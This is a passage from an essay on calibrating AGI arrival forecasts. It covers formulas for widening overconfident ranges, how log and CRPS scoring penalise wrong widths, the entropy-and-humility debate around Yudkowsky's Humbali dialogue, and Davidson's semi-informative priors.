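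For now, we can only check forecasts of AGI dates indirectly, by testing shorter-term forecasts, and it isn't clear how well this works. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to what AI can do in ordinary work. Sarma and colleagues recommend regular tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, but they regard applying the results to long-range forecasts as an open problem.

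One way to test forecasts without waiting for the outcome is to check how much people's ranges conflict. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) contains about 30 questions, half of which require a 90% range. Suppose that people's ranges on one of these questions conflicted so much that no single value lay inside more than half of them. At least half of the ranges would then be wrong, whatever the answer turned out to be. This would not show whether the ranges were too narrow or in the wrong place, and it would not prove overprecision in general. If only 50% of the ranges on one question contained the answer, the overall rate across 15 range questions could still be 90%, as long as the other 14 averaged 93%.

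We can apply the same test to AGI dates today, but it only detects narrow ranges. Kokotajlo's and Ord's 80% intervals overlap by more than twenty years, so both could easily contain the true date, and their different medians are not evidence that either interval is too narrow.

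## How far should a range be stretched, and what does a wrong amount cost?

If a forecaster's misses come from ranges that are too narrow, and the errors follow a normal curve, the stretch factor can be calculated from the hit rate alone. Andrew Gelman published the simplest version of this calculation in December 2025, using Alpert and Raiffa's finding that people's 50% ranges contain the truth only about a third of the time. The middle third of a normal curve extends 0.43 standard deviations either side of the centre, and the middle half extends 0.67. People's 50% ranges therefore need to be wider by a factor of 0.67/0.43, or about 1.56, which Gelman rounds to 1.5. He then multiplies by 3 if he wants a 95% range.

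The same arithmetic works for other percentages. An 80% range should extend 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the median. If such ranges contain the truth only half the time, they extend 0.67 standard deviations, so the stretch factor k is 1.28/0.67, or about 1.9. The table applies several hit rates to the running example, whose 80% range is 2 to 12.5 years.

| Hit rate of 80% ranges | Stretch factor k | Stretched 80% interval | Chance of arrival within 2 years |
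|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 1.07 | 1.9 to 13.3 years | 11.5% |
| 68% | 1.29 | 1.5 to 16 years | 16% |
| 57% | 1.62 | 1.1 to 22 years | 21.5% |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.9 to 28.5 years | 25% |
| 39% | 2.51 | 0.5 to 50 years | 30.5% |

The top row uses the hit rate from Epoch AI's survey of forecasts for 2025. The 57% and 39% come from the quiz experiment in which people gave the two ends of a range separately or together. Correcting for the survey's hit rate would leave the running example almost unchanged, while correcting for the lowest quiz result would move its late end to 50 years.

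The factor can also change a good deal with the shape of the errors and with luck. If the errors follow a Cauchy curve, which has far fatter tails than a normal curve, a 50% hit rate calls for a factor of 3.1 instead of 1.9. A forecaster who gets 10 of 20 ranges right could easily have a long-run hit rate of anything from 27% to 73%, and the matching factors run from 3.7 down to 1.2. Even with 50 hits in 100, the factor could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.5.

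### What happens to the running example

Stretching a range by a factor of 1.9 on the logarithmic scale raises the ratio between each end and the median to the power of 1.9. In the running example, the late end is 2.5 times the median, and 2.5 to the power of 1.9 is about 5.7, so the new late end is 5.7 times five years, or 28.5 years. The new early end is five years divided by 5.7, or 0.9 years. Stretching in plain years would instead multiply the gaps of 3 and 7.5 years between the median and the ends by 1.9. The range would then run from 0.7 years ago to 19 years from now, with about 15% of the probability in the past.

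The chance of arrival within one year rises from about 1% to 12%, and within two years from 10% to 25%. The chance of a wait of more than twenty years rises from 3% to 15%. The median stays at five years, but the average wait nearly doubles, from 6.5 to 12.6 years, and the peak of the curve moves from three years away to less than ten months away.

People's poor performance on quizzes is a weak reason to believe all of that. A forecaster may know a lot about the next twelve months, for instance which AI systems are in training and how long a new data centre takes to build, but very little about the 2040s. This is a reason to stretch the late side of the range further than the early side, which a single factor cannot do.

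### Learning the correction from past forecasts

*Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) uses a separate multiplier for each side of the range and a third for the median. If an expert states a low value L, a median R and a high value U, the corrected median is βR. The corrected low value lies α_L(R − L) below it, and the corrected high value α_U(U − R) above it. An expert who is too sure on the high side has an α_U greater than 1. The Bayesian method starts with vague priors for the three multipliers and updates them on the expert's resolved forecasts, which gives a distribution of plausible corrections.

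One test of the method used estimates of how many radar-tracked objects had gone into orbit in each of 26 years. One expert's 90% ranges missed the true figure 18 times, when two or three misses would have been normal. The expert's medians rose smoothly from 242 to 680, while the true figures varied erratically between 12 and 823. The fitted multipliers were about 2.1 for the low side, 7.7 for the high side and 0.41 for the median, which means the expert's ranges were far too narrow and the medians were about two and a half times too high. For the following year, the expert gave a median of 712 and a range of 572 to 865, which the method changed to a median of 335 and a range of 2 to 1,490.

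A second version pools seven experts and can correct a new expert who has no record by assuming that they resemble the others. It changed a hypothetical range of 400 to 500 into one of 38 to 1,202. An earlier method, by Shlyakhter, applied the same inflation factor to every expert.

Both of Clemen and Lichtendahl's versions need past forecasts that are exchangeable with the new one, meaning there is no reason in advance to expect the new one's errors to behave differently. That is plausible for the 27th year of a series. An AI forecaster might build up 26 resolved forecasts of benchmark scores within a year or two, but a forecast of next December's benchmark score is not obviously exchangeable with a forecast of when AGI will arrive. *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) relaxes part of the assumption by letting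 an expert's bias depend on the size of the true value. Even a model like this would need some resolved cases with long waits before it would be much use for correcting forecasts of long waits.

Economic forecasts show what happens as the horizon lengthens. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, studied a European Central Bank survey in which experts divide their probability among a number of bins, C, for inflation, growth or unemployment. The method adjusts each cumulative probability F, the chance that the outcome falls in a given bin or a lower one, with a single parameter γ:

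(C − 1)F′ / (1 − F′) = [(C − 1)F / (1 − F)]^γ

A γ below 1 moves every F towards 1/C, and a γ above 1 moves it away. Because the fixed point is 1/C and not the median, using a γ below 1 to make a forecast humbler can also shift its median. If the running example had ten bins and γ were 0.62, the value that best fitted one expert's inflation forecast, the forecast would move later. The chance of AGI within two years would stay at 10%, but the chance within five years would fall from 50% to 30%, and the chance within 12.5 years from 90% to 63%.

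Choosing γ with hindsight naturally improved the forecasts a lot. Han and Budescu also ran a fairer test, in which they took γ from the previous round and applied it to the next. For the current year, this improved about 79% of individual forecasts and cut the average Brier score for inflation (a measure of squared error, so lower is better) from 0.090 to 0.061. For the year after next, it raised the inflation score from 0.275 to 0.365 and made the growth and unemployment scores worse too. Part of the problem is that nobody can fit γ for a forecast five years ahead until the five years have passed, and by then the economy may have changed. Also, while most forecasts needed flattening, a minority needed strong sharpening.

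AGI forecasting is in a worse position than the five-year economic forecasts. The economists at least get a new inflation figure every year.

Physicists have a way of widening that doesn't need a record of resolved forecasts at all. The Particle Data Group (PDG) averages published measurements of the masses, lifetimes and other properties of particles, and PDG's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) explains what the group does when measurements disagree by more than their stated errors allow. For each measurement, it divides the distance from the average by the stated error and squares the result. The sum of these squares, χ², should come to about N − 1 for N measurements. If it is moderately larger, PDG multiplies the error of the average by a scale factor:

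S = √(χ² / (N − 1))

Suppose two laboratories report 10 ± 1 and 14 ± 1. Each is two errors away from the average of 12, so χ² is 8 and S is 2.8. Multiplying by S raises the error of the average from 0.7 to 2 and leaves the average at 12. PDG doesn't know which laboratory was too sure, so it assumes that both understated their errors by the same factor. It doesn't shrink the errors when measurements agree better than expected. When they disagree very badly, it may give no average, or it may make an educated guess at the error.

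The rule could be applied to forecasts of AGI's arrival, which look a bit like measurements of one unknown number, but it would often leave them unwidened. Kokotajlo's median is 4 years away and Ord's is 12, but their ranges are so broad on a logarithmic scale that χ² is only about 0.35, where 1 would be normal (this ignores the difference between the milestones they forecast). More seriously, the rule assumes independent measurements. PDG selects its data partly to reduce correlations, but AI forecasters look at the same benchmark results and read each other's essays. If they all share a mistake, their medians will be close together and χ² will be small.

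### Correcting twice

Gelman applies his factor only to a first, naive range, but most published AGI forecasts are not naive. Kokotajlo, for example, had already widened his model's output by hand.

Suppose the forecaster in the running example had started with 2 to 12.5 years, correctly stretched this by 1.9, and published only the result, 0.9 to 28.5 years. A reader who has heard that experts are overconfident stretches it by 1.9 again and gets a range from about two months to 137 years. Ranges stretched twice like this would contain the truth more than 98% of the time, despite being labeled 80%. The reader can avoid this by using a hit rate measured on the same kind of range, published or naive, as the one being corrected. The AI Futures Project makes this easier by publishing its model's output next to its members' adjusted forecasts, although the people who chose the model's inputs also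 knew about overprecision and may have already allowed for it.

Forecasters may also narrow their ranges deliberately if they expect readers to widen them. Clemen and Lichtendahl quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who warned in 1971 that if an expert suspects you of adjusting his judgments, the two of you may be "on the escalator to perdition". Someone who wants readers to believe 2 to 12.5 years, and expects them to stretch the range by 1.9, would have to publish 3.1 to 8.1 years. Readers who caught on would stretch it further. Clemen and Lichtendahl admit that they have no strong counterargument, though they think most experts would rather be calibrated than manipulate their ranges this way. That may be too hopeful for AGI, where some forecasters also want to influence policy.

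### Can people learn to widen their own ranges?

Gelman sent his rule to the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who doubted that any mathematical fix would work consistently. Baron saw overprecision as a psychological problem and thought some psychological techniques might help a lot.

*Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) provides good support for the doubt. In the first experiment, 594 people gave probabilities for quantities such as the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in an American city. On average, their distributions were slightly narrower than the real ones. They should have been wider, because participants had to allow for not knowing the real distribution as well as for differences between commuters. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Participants who were told the true median placed their distributions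 more accurately but made them no narrower. Both groups seem to have described how much commuting times vary and left out their own ignorance.

If that is how overprecision usually arises, no single factor can be right for every forecaster. Independent sources of uncertainty combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. A forecaster who knows the real distribution perfectly doesn't need to stretch the range, one whose ignorance is as large as the variation in the world needs a factor of √2 (about 1.4), and one whose ignorance is twice as large as that variation needs √5 (about 2.2).

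Baron's hope for psychological techniques has fared less well. Clemen and Lichtendahl cite a review of five studies in which training always reduced this kind of overconfidence but never eliminated it. Training can also overcorrect. One commercial course improved intelligence analysts' ranges, but on questions with two possible answers, where they were already underconfident, it made them more so. The course had apparently taught them to be less confident in general, rather than to notice when they were wrong.

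In *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision*, Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2023) compared several techniques in two experiments with general knowledge questions. They asked some people to consider hypothetical bets on their answers and others to think of reasons they might be wrong, but neither technique reduced overprecision much. Automatically stretching a person's first range and then asking for the whole distribution again over the wider range worked better. This combines Gelman's approach with Baron's, since a formula widens the range but a person looks at the result and decides what to believe. Someone forecasting AGI could do the same with the stretched running example, and might well reject a 12% chance of arrival within a year while keeping the long late tail.

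Changing the question can also help. Haran's *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates* describes a method called SPIES, in which the full range of possible values is divided into intervals, people give each interval a probability, and a range is calculated from their answers. In one experiment, 103 Pittsburgh residents forecast the city's high temperature a month ahead. Ranges produced with SPIES contained the actual temperature more often than those produced by asking for a 90% range or for its two ends separately. Most earlier techniques had brought only modest improvements, which vanished once people went back to giving ranges in the ordinary way. Practice with SPIES sometimes improved the ranges people later gave in the ordinary way. But wider ranges may not mean that people are less confident. Hu and Simmons found that filling in a full distribution made participants more confident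 in their best guess.

*How To Survey Confidence*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes one of the more encouraging results for experts. The researchers asked for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and only then asked how confident the expert was in the range. The resulting 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time. Assuming a normal curve, these ranges need to be widened by a factor of about 1.3, or anything from 1.1 to 1.5 given the uncertainty in the hit rate. Widening them by 1.9, the factor based on the classic quiz results, would make them too wide.

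### The price of the wrong width

The scoring rule determines whether it is better for a range to be too wide or too narrow, though people who advise widening often say that too wide is better.

The logarithmic score, or log score, looks only at the probability density that the forecast put on the actual outcome. The loss is minus the logarithm of that density, so a forecaster who put almost nothing there loses a great deal. Suppose the truth follows a normal curve and the forecast has the right centre but k times the right width. Compared with a perfect forecast, the average extra loss is

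ln k + 1/(2k²) − 1/2

The ln k term is the penalty for spreading the same probability over a wider range. The 1/(2k²) term is the penalty for outcomes that land far from the centre, relative to the forecaster's own spread. This second term grows very quickly as k shrinks.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative probability curve, which rises gradually from 0 to 1, with one that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome. It squares the gap between the curves at each possible value and adds up the squared gaps across all values, so the score is in the same units as the forecast.

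| Width compared with the right width | Extra log loss | Extra CRPS loss, in true standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.90 | 0.09 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Four fifths | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| 1.25 times | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| Double | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Triple | 0.65 | 0.27 |

The log score penalises a forecast with half the right width two and a half times as much as one with double the right width. The half-width forecast gives the outcome about 45% of the density that a perfect forecast would (as a geometric average), and the double-width forecast gives it about 73%. Under the CRPS, however, the penalty for double the right width is exactly twice the penalty for half. Width errors of about a quarter carry very little penalty under either score, so the choice between a k of 1.5 and 1.6 hardly matters.

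Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, proved that these preferences are general. The CRPS favours the narrower error whenever forecast and truth have the same shape and differ only in scale. The log score favours the wider one for most of the common families they checked, including normal curves on a logarithmic scale, like the running example. Both scores are "proper", meaning that no forecast can beat the true distribution on average, so they differ only in which wrong forecasts they penalise more. This difference changed the rankings in a COVID-19 forecasting project, where one of ten leading teams was sixth under the log score and second under the CRPS. Teams with broad forecasts generally did at least as well under the log score as under the CRPS.

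The penalty for a wrong width also depends on the units. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) points out that the CRPS tends to grow with the size of the quantity being forecast, while the log score is less sensitive to it. If the running example were exactly right, halving its width on the logarithmic scale would worsen the CRPS by about 0.2 years, and doubling it would worsen the CRPS by about 0.67 years. The gap between these penalties is larger in plain years because most of the added width is at the late end, where a small proportional change covers many years.

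A forecaster deciding whether to stretch a range doesn't know the right width. Suppose the running example either has the right width already or needs to be stretched by a factor of 1.9. Under the log score, stretching unnecessarily worsens the expected score by 0.28, while failing to stretch when needed worsens it by 0.66. Stretching is therefore better if the chance that it is needed exceeds about 30%. Under the CRPS, the two mistakes add the same number of years to the expected loss, because losses are larger in absolute terms when the right width is 1.9 times as large. The threshold is then 50%, so the CRPS gives no reason to favor either the narrow or the wide range here.

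The forecaster can also stretch the range part of the way. If the two cases are equally likely, the normal curve with the lowest expected log loss is stretched by a factor of about 1.5, which gives the running example an 80% interval of 1.2 to 20 years.

All these figures assume that the median is right. If AGI forecasts are too late, so that events arrive in 40% of the expected time, the unstretched forecast has an extra log loss of 0.82. The best possible stretch, about 1.6, reduces this to 0.49, while moving the median to two years removes it. Stretching is therefore a reasonable hedge for people who suspect a bias but don't know its direction.

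## Does admitting that one may be wrong push a forecast towards ignorance?

Calculating a stretch factor requires a record of past misses, but a more sweeping argument for widening does not. According to this argument, everyone might be wrong, so everyone should move some way towards the most uncertain forecast possible. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky gives this argument to a fictional character called Humbali and then attacks it. If Humbali is right, a forecaster who keeps admitting that they may be wrong will drift towards ignorance and towards later dates for AGI.

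### Humbali's argument

The dialogue is mostly about attempts to predict when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with biology. Its main target is a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, which estimated how much computing power it would take to train a neural network the size of a human brain, and when that much would become affordable. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky declined to name a year, but admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

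Humbali thinks Yudkowsky's forecast is overconfident. Humbali argues that a forecast with an earlier median puts more probability on each year in which AGI might arrive, so it has lower entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. To the extent that Yudkowsky might be wrong, the argument goes, he should move towards maximum entropy. Open Philanthropy's forecast has more entropy than his, so he should move towards it, which would make his median later.

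The arithmetic is right. Entropy is −∑ p log p, where p is the probability of each year. It is zero when one year has all the probability, and for a fixed number of years it is highest when they are all equally likely. The running example has the same entropy as a forecast spread evenly over about 15 years. A curve fitted to Open Philanthropy's percentiles has the same entropy as an even spread over more than a century. Humbali thinks a median about 30 years away, with the probability spread over the next century, is about as confident as anyone should be, so he isn't asking for total ignorance.

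Yudkowsky says that nobody at Open Philanthropy argued like this, though he had met one person who was offended that he wasn't moving towards the organisation's dates. Forecasters do sometimes take a similar step. In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Halstead listed things that the model leaves out. Higher expected spending on computing power and signs that AI was catching up with human researchers' judgement pointed to earlier dates, while possible problems with AI's reasoning and alignment pointed to later ones. He added "Other unknown unknowns, which should shift the median later." Most of the omissions he could name pointed to earlier dates, so to think that the ones he couldn't name would cause delay, he needed a reason beyond the possibility of error, such as a record of projects taking longer than their models predicted.

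### Forecasts that only look humble

Yudkowsky replies by taking the argument further than Humbali wants to. Suppose somebody reasons that our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so it will probably need about as long again. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away has enormous entropy, but it implies about a 99% chance that AGI won't arrive in the next 1,000 years. Humbali has to admit that anyone who claimed to be 99% sure of that would sound overconfident.

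Humbali then retreats to the claim that a median of 30 years is as uncertain as a forecast can be. A later median would mean that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years, and an earlier one that it probably will. But the same reasoning would justify a median of any other number of years. When Yudkowsky asks why everyone should fall back on this forecast, Humbali appeals to the opinions of people he considers credible, which is an argument for deferring to them and has nothing to do with entropy.

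Rafael Harth gave a simpler example in a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. If we spread the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next 10,000 years, the entropy is extremely high, but the chance of AGI is only 0.1% within ten years and 1% within a century. A government that used this forecast to decide whether it needs to prepare this decade would be very confident that it doesn't.

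The two examples work because entropy over years measures uncertainty about the exact year, while most people want to know whether AGI will arrive within some period. The most uncertain answer to a yes-or-no question is 50%. A forecast can give 50% for both the next ten years and the next hundred only if it gives AGI no chance of arriving in the ninety years in between. So a forecaster who is as uncertain as possible about one question must be fairly confident about others.

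### Entropy depends on a starting measure

The AI researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, identified the mathematical problem in another comment. Entropy has no meaning until somebody chooses a base measure, which sets how much each stretch of time counts before any evidence comes in. If p(t) is the forecast's density at time t and m(t) is the base measure, the entropy is

H = −∫ p(t) ln[p(t)/m(t)] dt

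Humbali tacitly assumes that every year counts equally, which makes the base measure m constant. If the base measure can be scaled to add up to 100% and there are no other constraints, the maximum-entropy distribution is the scaled base measure itself. Telling people to move towards maximum entropy therefore means telling them to move towards whatever starting point someone has chosen. Dalrymple suggests that a better name for the principle of maximum entropy would be "the principle of minimum updating".

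Some problems have an obvious starting point. Swapping two cards in a shuffled deck leaves us in the same state of knowledge, so every order of the cards should be equally likely. Years are different, because reversing the order of the next thousand years would change the problem. The future also has no last year. If every year counts equally, we can always raise the entropy by spreading the probability over a longer period, so no maximum-entropy distribution exists. Any cut-off creates one, even 1.8 × 10^308 years (roughly the largest number a standard computer format can hold), but that gives us no reason to believe the result.

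We could instead count every tenfold increase in the waiting time equally, so that 1 to 10 years gets the same weight as 10 to 100 years. This is the log-uniform measure, and it is no less natural than the uniform one for a quantity that could be months or centuries. It needs a cut-off at the early end too. The choices lead to very different forecasts:

| What counts equally | Median | Chance of AGI within ten years |
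|---|---|---|
| Each year, up to 10,000 years | 5,000 years | 0.1% |
| Each tenfold increase, from 1 year to 10,000 years | 100 years | 25% |
| Each tenfold increase, from 1 day to 10,000 years | About 5 years | 54% |

Each of these has maximum entropy relative to its own base measure. Moving the running example towards the last of them would hardly change its median.

The choice of measure also affects which changes count as more humble. We could stretch the running example by 1.9 around its median, as before, or delay it by multiplying every date by 1.9, which moves the median to 9.5 years and the 80% interval to 3.8–24 years. If every year counts equally, both changes raise the entropy by ln 1.9. If every tenfold increase counts equally, stretching still raises it by ln 1.9, but the delay doesn't change it. So asking for more entropy doesn't determine whether to widen a forecast or delay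 it. Even in Humbali's units, entropy can rise while the median gets earlier, for example if we stretch the forecast by 1.9 and move the median from five years to four.

A commenter called TekhneMakre pointed out that if Yudkowsky becomes less sure of his forecast and its entropy rises, the forecast can still move further from Open Philanthropy's, because Yudkowsky might spread probability over dates that Open Philanthropy considers unlikely. TekhneMakre also found a version of Humbali's first claim that is true. Doubt raises entropy if we measure entropy relative to the distribution that a forecaster would fall back on after discovering a mistake. But this is nearly true by definition, and the median could move either way, depending on the fallback.

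Dalrymple also described a way to make Humbali's retreat to his friends' opinions coherent. A community could measure every forecast against its typical view and make people pay for departing from it, for instance by betting. That might discourage rash forecasts, but it wouldn't make the typical view a neutral description of ignorance.

### Is the doubt already in the forecast?

Adele Lopez, another commenter, answered Humbali that the uncertainty must already be "priced in", so the distribution shouldn't change until new evidence arrives. In the running example, the forecaster already gives a 10% chance to a wait of more than 12.5 years, partly because their reasoning may be wrong. Yudkowsky says something similar in the dialogue, but Humbali still wants him to doubt the whole distribution, including its tails.

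Lopez's answer is right for an ideal forecaster, but real people often don't account for all of their own ignorance, as the quiz experiments suggest. A hit rate is new evidence, so using it to widen a forecast is consistent with Lopez's answer. It also shows roughly how much to widen, whereas the question "What if you're wrong?" gives no amount and, as Yudkowsky points out, sounds just as forceful after a correction as before.

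Yudkowsky does move his own dates a little later, because events have usually taken longer than he expected. As a young man, for example, he wore a T-shirt that said "Singularity 2005". He corrects in one direction because his past errors were mostly in one direction. If events started arriving sooner than he expected, the same method would give him reason to stop.

A forecaster who widened the range every time somebody asked Humbali's question would never finish. Here is what happens to the running example after repeated stretches by 1.9:

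| Number of stretches | 80% interval | Chance of AGI within one year | Chance of a wait of over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 12.5 years | 1% | Almost zero |
| One | 0.9 to 28.5 years | 12% | Almost zero |
| Two | 2 months to 137 years | 27% | 2% |
| Three | 3 days to 2,700 years | 37% | 14% |

Stretching leaves the median at five years in every row, so it doesn't support the second half of Humbali's argument, that doubt makes the median later. The early dates gain as much probability as the late ones. After three stretches, there is a 6% chance that AGI arrives within a day. If the stretching went on forever, half the probability would end up at the present moment and the other half in the infinitely distant future.

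Humbali's drift towards later dates requires a different procedure, such as spreading the probability evenly over a longer period starting now with each round of doubt. The median then moves later without limit. Critics are therefore right that widening leads to ignorance if it never stops, and right to ask which scale or fallback the forecaster is using. Their objection doesn't apply to widening a forecast once, by a factor calculated from a hit rate.

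### Three kinds of error

In his reply to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Nate Soares, who ran the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, asks what a forecaster might have got wrong. He imagines someone who starts with prior probabilities for hypotheses and updates them according to how well each predicted the evidence. That person can misread the evidence, miscalculate, or fail to think of the right hypothesis.

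Correcting misread evidence means undoing an update. Suppose a forecaster narrowed a range because an AI system did very well on a test, and then learned that the system had seen the answers in training. Going back to the earlier range would probably widen the forecast. But undoing an update can also narrow a forecast. In Soares's example, someone who thinks they have seen a counterexample to gravity becomes much less sure what will happen to a dropped phone. When they discover their mistake, they can be confident again that it will fall.

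The right response to a miscalculation depends on its direction. People who know they overrate a certain kind of evidence can give it less weight. For example, fixing the bug in the AI Futures Project's first model called for later dates, not a wider range. If forecasters who don't know the direction treat every hypothesis as having predicted the evidence about equally well, they discard the information in that evidence and return to the prior. Making all the prior probabilities equal would be worse. Endlessly many complicated hypotheses fit everything seen so far but predict different things for tomorrow, and a forecaster who gave them all as much weight as the simple ones could never learn anything.

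Soares thinks that by far the most common mistake is to miss hypotheses. Even though we can't list the hypotheses we have missed, we can sometimes say what they are likely to have in common. In an earlier scene in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, for example, somebody estimates that creating AGI will take 10^43 computer operations, the total that all brains performed in the course of evolution. Humbali admits that this figure may be wrong, but says the error could equally well be in either direction, so we should widen the range and keep it centred on 10^43. Yudkowsky replies that the error was predictably in one direction. Researchers look for methods that need less computation, and knowledge accumulates, so an estimate based on the crudest known method is almost certainly too high.

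Soares concedes that allowing for missed hypotheses tends to mean widening the error bars until they include the kinds of surprises that actually happen. He objects only to adding entropy "for modesty's sake". In practice, he and advocates of widening may often do the same thing, but they differ over how to decide how much to widen and on which side. The early side of the range should gain more probability if the missed hypotheses are mostly cheaper ways to build AGI, and the late side should if they are mostly unforeseen obstacles. Some forecasters represent these possibilities with a mixture of distributions.

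His alternative to maximum entropy is less helpful. He says a forecaster who has lost confidence should fall back on a prior that favours simple hypotheses, which in practice means looking for a few deep regularities in the world. This rules out a median in the year 52,021. But "AI keeps improving at its recent rate" and "major technologies take longer than enthusiasts expect" are both simple, and the first suggests an earlier date for AGI than the second. People who disagree about AGI dates will often also disagree about which regularity to fall back on.

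The dispute over Open Philanthropy's estimate shows why general humility can't settle whether a forecast should change. Yudkowsky saw no reason to move his forecast towards 2050 because he thought the reasoning behind that date was worthless. Carl Shulman, a researcher, replied that growth in computing power had historically explained more of AI's progress than growth in the number of researchers, so forecasts should give it a prominent place. If Shulman is right, Yudkowsky should have given the estimate some weight. Whether he is right depends on what drives AI progress, and Yudkowsky could not have learned that by adopting the humility Humbali urged.

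### An attempt to state near-ignorance openly

Humbali never explains where his fallback comes from. Davidson (2021) tried to build one from explicit assumptions in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the conference that founded the field of AI. Every year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI research, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability they should give to AGI by 2036.

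Davidson started with a rule that the mathematician Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. Applied to AGI, the rule says that after N years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + 2). After 64 years without AGI, the chance of another 16 without it is 65/81, or about 80%, which leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

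This supposedly uninformative prior has absurd consequences. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, the founders of the field should have assigned a 50% chance to AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If we treat each day as a separate attempt, they should have assigned 50% to the first day. The starting date matters just as much. Yudkowsky's forecast with a median of 50,000 years comes from almost the same rule, but counts from the emergence of our species instead of from 1956. That change lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to about 0.03%.

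Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year of trying. He chose it by looking at other ambitious technologies that serious fields of research had set out to build, at technologies that transformed society, and at how long famous mathematical conjectures had taken to resolve. His central value was 1 in 300. It falls slowly as the failures accumulate, to 1 in 364 after 64 years, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He also tried counting attempts by the growth in total research effort or in the computing power behind the largest AI systems, instead of by calendar years. These were growing fast, so the same 16 years contained many more attempts. His estimates for 2036 were:

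| What counts as an attempt | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, with the clock starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

After weighting these methods and giving some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, Davidson arrived at a central estimate of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices that he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18% by 2036. The method deliberately leaves out almost everything people know about AI, but its results still vary this much because they depend on which past technologies are judged to resemble AGI and what date to start counting from. Davidson acknowledges that these judgements are subjective. He also found that the failure to build AGI so far was only weak evidence against its arriving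 soon. To get much below 5%, a forecaster had to start with the confident belief that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

In 2022 Epoch AI listed a weakness of the method, which was that its near-term probabilities were too high because it ignored how far AI systems still were from AGI. Since then, the kind of evidence the method ignores has mostly moved forecasts earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts of AGI went from about 50 years away to about five, even for definitions that include robotics. In the survey of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters were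 among the furthest off, while the leaders of AI companies had expected slightly more progress than there was.

None of this refutes Davidson's 8%, which he offered as a starting point for people to update. It also wouldn't take overwhelming evidence to move far from 8%. Evidence that is about 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't would raise it to 50%. But the same evidence would raise Davidson's low estimate of 1% to only about 10%, and his high estimate of 18% to about 72%.

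## Does stretching everyone's forecast hide real differences between forecasters?

Stretching every forecast by the same factor on a logarithmic scale doesn't change anyone's median, and a forecast that was twice as wide as another stays twice as wide. But it can change the order of the 10th percentiles. Suppose two people have medians of 4 and 6 years and 10th percentiles of 2 and 2.2 years. Stretching both forecasts by a factor of 1.9 moves the 10th percentiles to 1.1 and 0.9 years, so the person with the later median now gives the earlier date for a 10% chance of AGI.

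Stretching everyone's forecast by the same factor mainly shrinks the practical disagreement between forecasters. Suppose an early forecaster has a median of 4 years and a late forecaster has a median of 16, both with a standard deviation of 0.7 on the logarithmic scale, about the same as in the running example. The early forecaster gives a 62% chance of AGI within five years, and the late one gives 5%. Multiplying both standard deviations by 1.9 changes these chances to 57% and 19%.

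### How much evidence a stretch removes

We can measure the loss by asking how strongly AGI's arrival would favour one forecaster over the other. Let x be the logarithm of the arrival time, E and L the logarithms of the early and late medians, and σ the standard deviation they share. The logarithm of the ratio between the probability densities that the two forecasters gave to the outcome is

[(x − L)² − (x − E)²] / (2σ²)

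If the early forecaster is right, x is E on average, and the expected value of this expression is (L − E)²/(2σ²). With medians of 4 and 16 years, L − E is ln 4, or 1.386, which gives about 1.96 nats (the unit of evidence for natural logarithms), or odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the early forecaster.

Stretching replaces σ with kσ but doesn't change the numerator, so the evidence from any outcome falls by a factor of k². At k = 1.9, the expected evidence falls from 1.96 nats to 0.54 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 1.7 to 1.

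After stretching, events take longer to show who was right. About eight years without AGI would favour the late forecaster by 5 to 1 under the original forecasts, but reaching the same odds under the stretched forecasts would take about 31 years. Shorter-term questions help, but the two forecasters would need k² times as many as before stretching. If they disagreed this much on a series of independent questions, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about two questions on average before stretching and six after.

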